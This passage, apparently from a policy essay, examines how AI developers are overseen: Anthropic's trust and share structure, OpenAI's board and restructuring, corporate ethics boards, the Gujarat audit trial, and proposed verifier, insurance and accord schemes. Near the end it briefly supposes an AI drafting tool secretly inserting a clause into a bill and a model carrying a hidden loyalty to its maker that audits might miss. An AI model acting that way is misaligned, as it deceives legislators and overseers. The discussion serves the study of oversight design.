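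Four of the five seats are currently filled, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, runs a global health organisation. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Only Shah remains from the original five, who included Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on AI alignment. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. People with this experience may well choose good directors, but they would find it harder to notice if the company's engineers were misleading those directors about a model.

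The Trust is also easier to change than its control of the board suggests. In 2023 Anthropic described three ways to alter the Trust's powers. The trustees could agree on a change with the company's board or with the other stockholders, or a large enough supermajority of stockholders could make one without the trustees' consent. The Trust's lawyers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the required supermajority would grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful.

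*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the trustees could do anything that stockholders disliked. In July 2026 Yoshino and Lemos were still complaining that the Trust's governing agreement was secret. Anthropic defends the Trust as an experiment and says that people rarely get such things right first time. That is a fair reason to allow amendments, but not to keep the rules for making them secret. The Trust is also meant to balance investors' interests, so it is weaker if investors can amend it.

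Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The listing gave outside investors very little influence, though listings normally give them more. The seven co-founders hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, so the public can't outvote them however many shares it buys. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes a warning in the filing that the company may make decisions that conflict with its financial interests and lower the share price.

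This protects the trustees from impatient investors but less so from the founders. The founders' share elects the three directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. If those three vote together, they need only one of the Trust's four directors for a majority. On thezvi's reading of the filing, the founders can also overrule the Trust if the employees, who hold a special class of voting shares, side with them.

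The founders' share lapses once their holding company has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days. The Trust's share has no expiry date, so the Trust may gain power when the founders leave. But by then the company may already have made its riskiest decisions.

The Trust was intended to make Anthropic's board more independent. But because it controls most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of the usual rules on independence. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that handles board nominations.

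Investors without votes can still sell their shares. Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895.4 billion on purchases and leases, mostly for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could survive a delayed model. But a director who wanted a long delay would have to consider those commitments, regardless of who appointed her.

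Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Dario Amodei promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure". Nine months earlier, the company had dropped its pledge on safeguards. Earlier versions of the policy that contained the pledge said that the board would consult the Trust before approving changes, but this did not give the Trust a veto. If the trustees opposed the change, they did not prevent it, and if they supported it, the Trust offers little protection against a mistake that trustees and executives make for the same reason.

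### The board that fired Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board used its greatest power and fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. It said he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, but gave few details. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

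The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't run the company without the staff. As with the Hong Kong police in 1977, the people under supervision were too useful to lose. Many employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. The directors may also have been wrong. A law firm that later investigated the dispute found that trust had broken down but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Because the board had explained so little, employees and the public had no good way to judge its decision at the time.

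Altman's removal and return started OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The company first proposed to end the non-profit's oversight of the business, but a charity needs the cooperation of state officials for such a change. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. She and California's attorney general pressed OpenAI to keep the non-profit in charge of a new public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit.

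The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions that OpenAI accepted in October 2025 after a year of review. The main ones are:

- The non-profit appoints the directors of the new company and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore stockholders' financial interests.
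- The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, even if the risk is below the threshold at which OpenAI's rules would normally stop it.
- The committee's chair can't be a director of the new company, but he can attend its board meetings and see whatever its directors see.
- Within a year, the non-profit must have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who don't also sit on the company's board.

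A signed memorandum from the California Department of Justice (2025) puts the mission-only rule in the company's certificate of incorporation, which is harder to change than a policy on a website. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, the attorneys general also get regular meetings and 21 days' notice of any restriction on the non-profit's governance rights, and have reserved the right to go to court. In the same article, Page Hedley, a former employee who had campaigned against the restructuring, describes the mission-only rule and the committee's power to halt releases as "silver linings".

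Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, was harsher in the Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). He called the non-profit's control "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Firing Altman might count as an attempt, but the result rather supports Weissman's view.

The conditions leave other weaknesses. Only two of the non-profit's directors must be people who don't sit on the company's board, so most of those who could overrule that board can also be members of it. The non-profit also received about a quarter of the company in the restructuring, which gives it a reason to want a profitable release. And OpenAI's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, is broad enough to justify many decisions. For example, a director could sincerely argue that releasing a model early benefits humanity more than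 delaying it.

The safety committee's decisions are not public. Owono complains that the committee did not stop OpenAI from adding mental health features to ChatGPT, although former employees and others had urged caution. The committee may have reviewed and approved the features, so their release doesn't show that the company ignored it. Outsiders would face the same uncertainty about the board committees that six technology companies promised in a White House accord in September 2026 if those committees also worked in private.

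### Two boards that fell apart

Google announced an outside council on AI ethics in March 2019. Its eight members were to meet four times a year. They could offer advice but had no power over any product. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew. Google abolished the council just over a week after announcing it, before it had met.

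Google had chosen the members itself and could not explain to its staff why these eight people should judge ethical questions for everyone. A council without James might have pleased the employees, but it would have given conservatives a reason to distrust it. The disagreement was about values, so choosing members with fewer financial interests would not have resolved it.

Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an ethics board that lasted much longer. In 2019 the board advised it not to put facial recognition on its cameras, and Axon agreed. Three years later the board voted 8–4 against even a limited trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. Soon afterwards a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon responded by announcing that it would develop Taser-armed drones for schools, a more ambitious plan than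 the trial the board had just rejected.

Nine members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned in June 2022, and the company paused its Taser drone project as their departure became public. Their resignations influenced the company more than their votes had. Few boards can do this twice, though, because a company can replace members who resign with more agreeable ones.

### When companies give way

Companies usually gave way to their overseers when they had little to lose by complying or when others made refusal damaging. Meta loses very little by restoring a post. In 2019 Axon could give up facial recognition without abandoning an existing product, and critics already doubted that the technology was accurate enough for police work. But Axon's chief executive was personally committed to armed drones, and he paused that project only under pressure from mass resignations and bad publicity.

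A board's formal power only partly explains what it can achieve. Axon's ethics board could only advise, but it helped to stop a weapon. OpenAI's board had the power to fire the chief executive, but he returned within a week of being fired. The outcomes differed mostly because public opinion supported Axon's advisers, while OpenAI's employees and largest investor opposed its directors, who had given potential supporters little explanation for the firing.

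A company's legal form still matters, because it determines who can step in when the overseer is too weak. OpenAI's original plan would have ended the non-profit's oversight, but it changed because the law gave two elected officials a say. Anthropic has never been a charity, so state officials have less power to enforce its promises. Its trustees would have to rely more on the directors they had appointed and on public support, which is hard to build when trustees work in private.

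Half a dozen cases can't prove much, and the record favours overseers who publish their decisions because private influence is harder to see. If a trustee privately talks Anthropic's directors out of a reckless release, nobody outside will hear about it. Directors may also be more careful because the Trust could remove them, even if it never does. Economists who study capture would add that private favours are just as hard to detect, so an absence of public conflict is weak evidence either way.

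### The case for having them anyway

The best argument for company-made overseers is that they can act before any law exists. A legislature might take years to agree on a rule about facial recognition, but Axon's advisers only had to persuade the company. Yoshino and Lemos accept that legislation is necessary. But they expect companies to move on to new technology before legislators have dealt with the old, so they want an institution that can respond in the meantime.

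Insiders can also learn things that outsiders can't. Axon's ethics board discussed armed drones before the public knew the company was considering them. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee can hear the company's directors discuss a model before its release, when a warning is most useful. A regulator who steps in after the release may be too late to prevent harm to users.

Overseers created by a company depend on its honesty for information. In 2021 the Oversight Board complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about "cross-check", a programme that applied Facebook's rules more leniently to celebrities and politicians. The Board could question the company but didn't know enough to ask the right questions, and it learned how large the programme was only after a whistleblower had given documents to the press.

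Owono offers companies a more selfish reason to accept oversight. She cites a study of 52 listed American companies, which found that those with formal arrangements for handling risks to society had less volatile share prices. The sample is small, and the result may only mean that steady, well-run businesses are more likely to set up such arrangements. Even if the arrangements do steady share prices, that would do little to persuade a developer that expects to earn billions from an early release.

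These bodies are easiest to defend as an addition to law. OpenAI's current arrangement at least lets state officials go to court if the company breaks its commitments, and a safety chair still attends when the company discusses a release. But a company may use its overseer as an argument against regulation. Legislators who hear that argument should ask what the overseer has ever stopped the company from doing, and whether the company would let the overseer's members answer in public.

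## Can auditors be independent of the companies that pay them?

A company can also hire its overseer from outside. Most auditing works this way, and an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. The best evidence on whether this conflict of interest can be fixed comes from factories in western India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly pollution audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured what came out of the chimneys and drains, and reported to the state pollution board. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate from the board every two years. They couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could decertify anyone who filed false reports.

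Hardly anyone trusted the audit results. A plant typically paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, often less than it cost to take the readings. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) concluded in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

The four economists (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan) worked with the board to test a different arrangement over two years. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. About half went on hiring auditors as before. The other half, chosen at random, got a new system with four parts:

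- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

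The colleges also checked a sample of the plants that still hired their own auditors. At these plants, 29% of audit readings wrongly put pollution within the legal limit, many of them just below it. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that 59% of plants broke the law on particulates, while standard audits caught 7%.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report that a pollutant was within the legal limit when it wasn't. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same season, and their reports were more truthful at the plants where the researchers had placed them, so the improvement wasn't due to the trial attracting more honest firms.

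Plants in the treatment group then polluted less. Six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the board reserved its harshest penalties, such as disconnecting a plant's electricity, for those far above the limit. Honest audits would probably have changed much less if the regulator had ignored them.

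The trial tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change addresses a weakness in the others. A higher fee alone won't stop a plant from secretly paying the auditor more. If plants still do the hiring, an auditor gains from a reputation for leniency even when someone rechecks his work. And random assignment achieves little if the fee is too low to pay for measurements.

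Gujarat adopted part of the package across the state in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, and plants pay a fixed fee. Companies can therefore still pay for their own audits, as long as they don't choose the auditor or set the fee. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) found that the board had still not introduced on-site rechecks, four years after the other changes. Officials read the audit reports instead. 3ie suggests that a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain the delay. Without rechecks, the chance of detection in the honesty condition falls, and nobody has tested whether the other changes work as well alone.

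### Ratings that the seller paid for

Credit rating agencies had the same conflict of interest, with far more money at stake. These agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that bundled home loans into securities usually chose the agency and paid for the grade. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later reported that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

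Overconfidence about house prices explains part of this failure, but Duflo and colleagues cite research that also points to bias. At one rating agency, the staff who monitored existing ratings judged complex mortgage securities more accurately than the staff who dealt with new business. Other researchers compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same company differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose.

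In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to new securities, so that sellers could no longer choose their own. Congress replaced the board with a study in the final law. Three years later, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

### Private verifiers with a public licence

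Most American proposals for auditing AI developers rely on independent verification organisations, which are private checkers that governments would license. Supporters think these organisations could recruit experts and update their tests faster than a government agency could.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, developed an early version of this idea, called "regulatory markets". *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) describes it as a system in which developers would have to pay private regulators for oversight, and governments would license those regulators and hold them to safety standards.

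*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which a private body would publish standards, audit each participating developer once a year and certify those that passed. To encourage developers to join, the scheme would bar victims from suing a certified developer for harm caused by a customer who misused its model, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. A government commission would license several competing bodies and could withdraw the licence of any that ignored violations.

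Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose owner doesn't compensate the victims when a customer uses it for fraud. He also worries that judges and juries with no expertise in AI would otherwise set the first AI safety standards through lawsuits. Weil replies that the liability shield weakens a developer's reason to be careful. A developer that can be liable for any harm looks for every cheap way to prevent it, while a certified one only has to meet the certificate's requirements.

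Congress has since considered compulsory versions. In June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this model, explains how it would work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, would license the verifiers. A verifier that found a serious threat would alert the US attorney general and the attorneys general of participating states, who could ask a court to intervene.

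A full bill followed on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply its verification rules to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Its main steps are:

1. An under secretary in the Commerce Department licenses verifiers that can show suitable methods and independence from the AI industry.
2. Each developer above the threshold hires one of them.
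3. The developer gives the verifier access to its staff, systems and unredacted records, including those on models it uses only internally.
4. At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't quietly ask for changes to the final version first.
5. The developer has 14 days to say how it will fix any problems, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether that is enough.
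6. If the verifier believes a catastrophe is imminent, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary may suspend the model.

The bill gives verifiers much better access than Meta's Oversight Board has, and fines developers up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. But developers choose and pay their own verifiers, and nothing in the bill stops them from switching to a more lenient one, though Commerce could add some protection when it writes the detailed rules on conflicts of interest. For a separate yearly audit, which also covers smaller developers, the bill forbids payments that depend on the result, but an auditor could still worry about losing next year's contract.

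A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be too dangerous and it had given no adequate warning. Fathom considers this threat central to the bill. It is a real incentive, but auditors under Gujarat's old system faced a similar one, since they needed certificates that the board could revoke. The threat didn't work there because hardly anyone repeated the measurements, and 29% of readings were falsely clean.

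The FRONTIER Act also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim would need clear and convincing evidence that the verifier's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. This protection may persuade cautious firms to enter the business, since few could survive a claim for billions of dollars. But a careless verifier would risk very little money, though it could still lose its licence and reputation.

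Weil also argues that to police verifiers properly, the government needs people who can question technical judgments and withstand pressure from powerful companies, and that if it had them, it would have less need for private verifiers. This overstates the problem somewhat, because repeating a fifth of the tests takes fewer experts than running all of them. But the government would still need some experts as good as the verifiers.

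### What is already law

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it in September as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. Several states have acted sooner, though mostly with voluntary schemes.

California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and directs the state's Government Operations Agency to set requirements for verifiers' expertise and independence, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. Developers do not have to hire a verifier. BSA, a software industry group, noted that legislators had amended the bill to make this clear, but still opposed it as premature. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public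 register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports.

Illinois requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Connecticut has approved a pilot with up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court but not protect it completely. Virginia has only ordered a study.

The FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law, would override state laws that place new duties on AI developers in auditing, risk transparency and incident reporting, according to BillTrack50. If it passed, developers would face one compulsory national system instead of several state ones, and states would find it harder to correct any weakness in that system.

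### A regulator that the industry runs

Other proposals would have a single body do the checking with its own staff. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers. Every broker has to obey it, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, can overrule it.

Thomas (2026) gives the most detailed plan in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, published by Lawfare. Developers of the largest models would have to join a body whose staff would write tests and inspect each company's work, from choosing training data to monitoring models after release. A developer that disputed a finding could appeal to the body's board, then to a federal supervisor and finally to a court.

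Thomas would fund the body through a levy on companies that sell computing power. They would pass the cost on to all their customers, so no developer could threaten to withhold its share. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three and serve for more than four years, and only the board could remove them. He thinks this protection from dismissal matters more since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which lets the president dismiss the heads of independent agencies.

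Thomas's method for choosing independent members is less convincing. A candidate would need majority support from both the industry members and the independent ones. He wants people whom the industry will respect, but the rule also lets developers block anyone they fear. Over several rounds of appointments, they could fill the independent seats with people who had never seriously opposed them.

Google published a similar plan in June 2026. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI company Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for selling in the United States. Bloomberg reported that month that the White House was reviewing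 another version that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. None of these plans has become law, and Thomas says his can't work fully without legislation.

Nguyen and colleagues think a body on this model could work but compare its funding to issuer-paid credit ratings. They would separate three jobs. Money from outside the industry would pay for writing the standards, AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment, and institutions with a record of public service would run the tests. They also want companies to commit money and model access together for several years at a time, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either after a bad result.

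Thomas expects developers to support enforcement because each wants its rivals inspected. This seems right for a rule that burdens one company more than the others. Developers are less likely to support enforcing a rule that delays every company's releases, since they would all gain from weak enforcement.

### Evaluators at the next desk

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would match the commitment. An evaluator who sits among the engineers can hear about a problem before it appears in a written report, and can find out which records to ask for.

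No law requires these arrangements or specifies who chooses, pays or can dismiss the evaluators. A company that admits evaluators voluntarily can presumably stop admitting them. The pledges would be much stronger if an outside body appointed the evaluators and the contract barred the company from ending their access after a critical report.

Working closely with a company can also bias evaluators. Duflo and colleagues mention psychological research suggesting that auditors can't remain impartial once they are deeply involved with a client's interests, although their trial showed that better incentives can overcome at least some of the bias. Bank supervision is a closer comparison, because American regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The government employs these examiners, so the banks can't dismiss them. Even so, staff quoted in a confidential 2009 review for the Federal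 Reserve Bank of New York said they had watched colleagues start to side with the banks within weeks. Moving evaluators between companies would help, but each move would lose some of the knowledge that made it useful to place them there.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed a one-page agreement with President Trump. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as the administration now calls AI, has four layers:

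- Controls inside each company monitor models during training and use, including for dangerous biological or chemical abilities and for attempts to break into computer systems.
- An internal team makes sure that those controls work and fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor independently checks the controls and the monitoring.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports of both and oversees the response.

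The accord is voluntary. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding". According to Crowell & Moring, the text says only that turning its steps into law may make sense "over time". A separate group of officials, the Super Intelligence Force, is studying the wider risks of AI.

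On 3 December the White House announced a timetable after meeting the companies. CNA reports that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for its controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

These dates make the accord easier to check than most voluntary promises, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has an auditor, but they don't make the auditor independent. Each company hires its own, and the White House has announced no licence, fixed fee or second check. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they will help decide what their auditors look for. If a company replaced its auditor after a bad report, the accord would give nobody the power to object.

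### Make the insurer pay for mistakes

Weil, a law professor, proposes requiring every frontier developer to carry liability insurance. Private experts would still assess developers, but they would answer to the insurers. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risk would have to pay for the resulting harm, and one that overestimated it would lose the customer. Insurers could also refuse to renew a policy until the developer fixed a problem. The government would only have to set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, neither of which requires knowing which models are safe.

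Weil's best historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed to know which electrical equipment could cause fires. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, as AI developers would pay verifiers. Weil argues that the arrangement still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might injure, so they want the tests to be strict. But an AI model may harm people who never bought it.

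Ball's earlier paper contains a good reply, although he wasn't answering Weil. What an insurer owes depends on lawsuits, and Ball thinks they would price AI harms badly. Juries award very different sums for similar injuries. By the 1980s, uncertainty about awards had left makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to get any. If the same happened to AI developers, requiring insurance could stop a useful model as easily as a dangerous one. Weil answers that insurers have covered new risks before, including satellites and nuclear reactors, and can charge more when a developer's systems are hard to assess.

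Insurance works less well for the largest disasters. Suppose a developer is insured for up to $10 billion and has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. A fair premium, ignoring the insurer's costs, is $100 million. If the same 1% chance were of causing $1 trillion of damage, the average yearly harm would rise to $10 billion, but the premium would stay at $100 million because the insurer would still owe no more than $10 billion. The insurer would have little more reason than a paid auditor to assess the risk of the other $990 billion accurately.

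Weil accepts this. He would make insurers publish their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, and he would keep government oversight for risks too large to insure. He also suggests making every developer pay part of the cost of a catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do. Insurance seems a useful addition for harms that a court can put a price on and a company can pay for, but it wouldn't replace audits of the most dangerous models.

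### Which designs copy Gujarat?

The main designs differ most in who can replace the auditor.

| Design | Who picks the auditor? | Who pays? | Who licenses it? | Who can dismiss it? | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Usually the developer | The developer | Government | Government can withdraw the licence | Academic proposal |
| Opt-in certification with a liability shield | The developer | The developer | A government commission | The commission can withdraw the licence | Proposal from 2025 |
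| Great American AI Act | The developer | The developer | A federal testing centre | No fixed term protects the verifier | Draft, replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer | The developer | The Commerce Department | The developer can switch; Commerce can withdraw the licence | Bill, in a House committee in September 2026 |
| California's SB 813 | A developer that wants one | Whoever hires it | A state agency | The client; the agency can end its registration | Law from January 2027, voluntary |
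| Self-regulatory organisation (Lawfare version) | The organisation uses its own staff | A levy on computing providers | A federal agency supervises | The organisation's board controls the staff | Proposal |
| Embedded evaluators | No legal rule; the company admits them | No legal rule | Nobody | The company can end access | Voluntary pledges |
| White House accord | The company | The company | Nobody | The company | Voluntary agreement |
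| Compulsory insurance | The developer picks an insurer, which picks the assessors | The developer, through premiums | Government licenses the insurer | The insurer can replace the assessors | Proposal |

The self-regulatory organisation comes closest to the Gujarat arrangement on hiring and pay, because a developer could not choose its inspector or set the inspector's fee. Anthropic's policy framework has some similar protections. According to Fathom, it calls for pooled funding and for safeguards against developers shopping for a lenient evaluator. OpenAI's framework would let developers hire their own auditors.

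None of the designs includes routine, unannounced rechecks by a different auditor, but the FRONTIER Act lets the under secretary order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. If she did this for a random sample of reports and always sent a different verifier, the rechecks would work much like the visits from the engineering colleges. A few amendments could add the other changes by having Commerce assign a verifier to each developer, collect a fixed fee and pay the verifier itself.

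Random assignment would be harder with so few AI companies, though. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, and 42 audit firms worked there in the trial's first year. Perhaps half a dozen American developers would meet the FRONTIER Act's threshold. With five verifiers, each would expect to inspect every developer before long, and might go easy on one that could later offer its staff jobs. The plants were also small businesses, each with less than about $2 million of capital, so they couldn't spend $100 million on an election to change the rules.

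### Can the auditors keep up?

Paying qualified staff is easier than finding them. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. A team of 50 would cost $50 million, or about 1.5% of the yearly AI spending of the smallest developer that the FRONTIER Act would require to hire a verifier. But most people with the right experience already work for developers, and higher pay would move them between employers without increasing their number. Thomas proposes borrowing some company staff for the committees that draft rules. Nguyen and colleagues want scholarships in exchange for public service, and rules to stop evaluators from using the job as a step towards working for a developer.

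Auditors don't need to know everything developers know. The engineering colleges in Gujarat could measure smoke without being able to run a textile mill. But they had standard instruments, and nobody has an equivalent for AI. Nguyen and colleagues say the science of testing frontier models isn't settled. Models soon reach the top score on a test, testers often don't report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate may be out of date once the developer changes the system. Results also depend on the tools, memory and computing budget the tester gives the model.

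This makes rechecks less powerful. When a college measured twice the legal limit of dust and the auditor had reported half of it, the auditor had to explain the difference. But if two verifiers disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, both may have done honest work, so a verifier who had slanted her report could always blame the method. Shared testing equipment and full records of each test would make that excuse harder to use, which is a good reason to put them in place before relying on licences.

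Gujarat's plants also knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters harder that day. A developer could likewise prepare a model for a known test. Continuous monitoring, which the FRONTIER Act requires in some form, would help more than a single examination before release.

Even with perfect tests, a verifier would still have to decide what to conclude. In Gujarat the government set a legal limit and auditors reported a measurement. The FRONTIER Act's standard is instead whether a developer has reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. That is close to the question the welfare judge asked in the data-centre case. A verifier who counts faster medical research among the benefits could approve a model that a more cautious one would reject, without either being corrupt. If legislators want auditors to measure rather than make moral choices,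 they will have to set the limits themselves.

### What the audits would miss

These audits mainly cover the safety of AI models, and hardly any would look for the political manipulation that worries many advocates of a higher authority. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons, certain serious crimes by an AI system, or a loss of control. It excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The accord's controls focus on hacking and on biological and chemical dangers.

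A developer could pass all of these checks while secretly threatening a legislature or spending millions of dollars to defeat a candidate. An AI drafting tool that slipped a clause into a bill would probably pass too. Insurance wouldn't solve this problem, because a bad law rarely leaves a single victim who could sue for damages.

Verifiers with full access to a company's training records might still come across a model with a secret loyalty. Legislators could require them to look for one, and could also require tests of whether a model favours its maker when it drafts laws. Reports of such findings would often embarrass politicians as well as companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, the reports would go to an under secretary appointed by the commerce secretary, who works for the president.

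## Can a public body check the governments that create it?

In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce made Anthropic disable two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. No company's trustees or auditors are known to have done anything comparable. Officials lifted the order after 18 days. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) write in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that officials imposed and reversed the order at their own discretion rather than through any statutory process.

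A state can give a public body power that most other overseers lack. But governments also need checking, because they buy AI, use it in war, and reward or punish particular companies. A public body will find it difficult to check them if ministers can dismiss its members or close it.

### Protecting a regulator from ministers

Suppose a regulator is about to fine an AI company whose models handle much of the government's paperwork, and a minister wants her to drop the case. He has several options, and laws on independent agencies try to block each of them:

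- He can dismiss her. The law may allow this only for a listed cause, such as neglect of duty, so a disagreement about the case isn't enough.
- He can wait and appoint someone friendlier. A long fixed term makes him wait longer. If she belongs to a commission whose members' terms end in different years, he can replace only one or two people at a time.
- He can cut her budget. Britain's National Audit Office, which audits government departments, avoids this by taking its budget proposals to a commission of MPs instead of to the Treasury. The US Federal Reserve pays its costs from its own income.
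- He can ignore her. A court can order him to obey the law, but only if somebody with the right to sue brings a case.

These protections slow a determined government more than they stop it. At the start of 2012, Hungary ended its data protection supervisor's term almost three years early by replacing his office with a new authority. The European Union's highest court ruled in 2014 that this broke EU law, but by then the original term had nearly run out. A government with a majority in the legislature can often achieve the same result legally by abolishing the regulator or rewriting its powers.

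### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, had strong protections until recently. Its five commissioners served seven-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of any of these failings. He told them that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

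Slaughter sued and lost. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the limits on removing FTC commissioners were unconstitutional. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had protected commissioners from dismissal over policy.

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so anyone who uses it must answer to him. An agency uses that power whenever it carries out a law against private parties. The FTC does this when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own hearings, or sues them.

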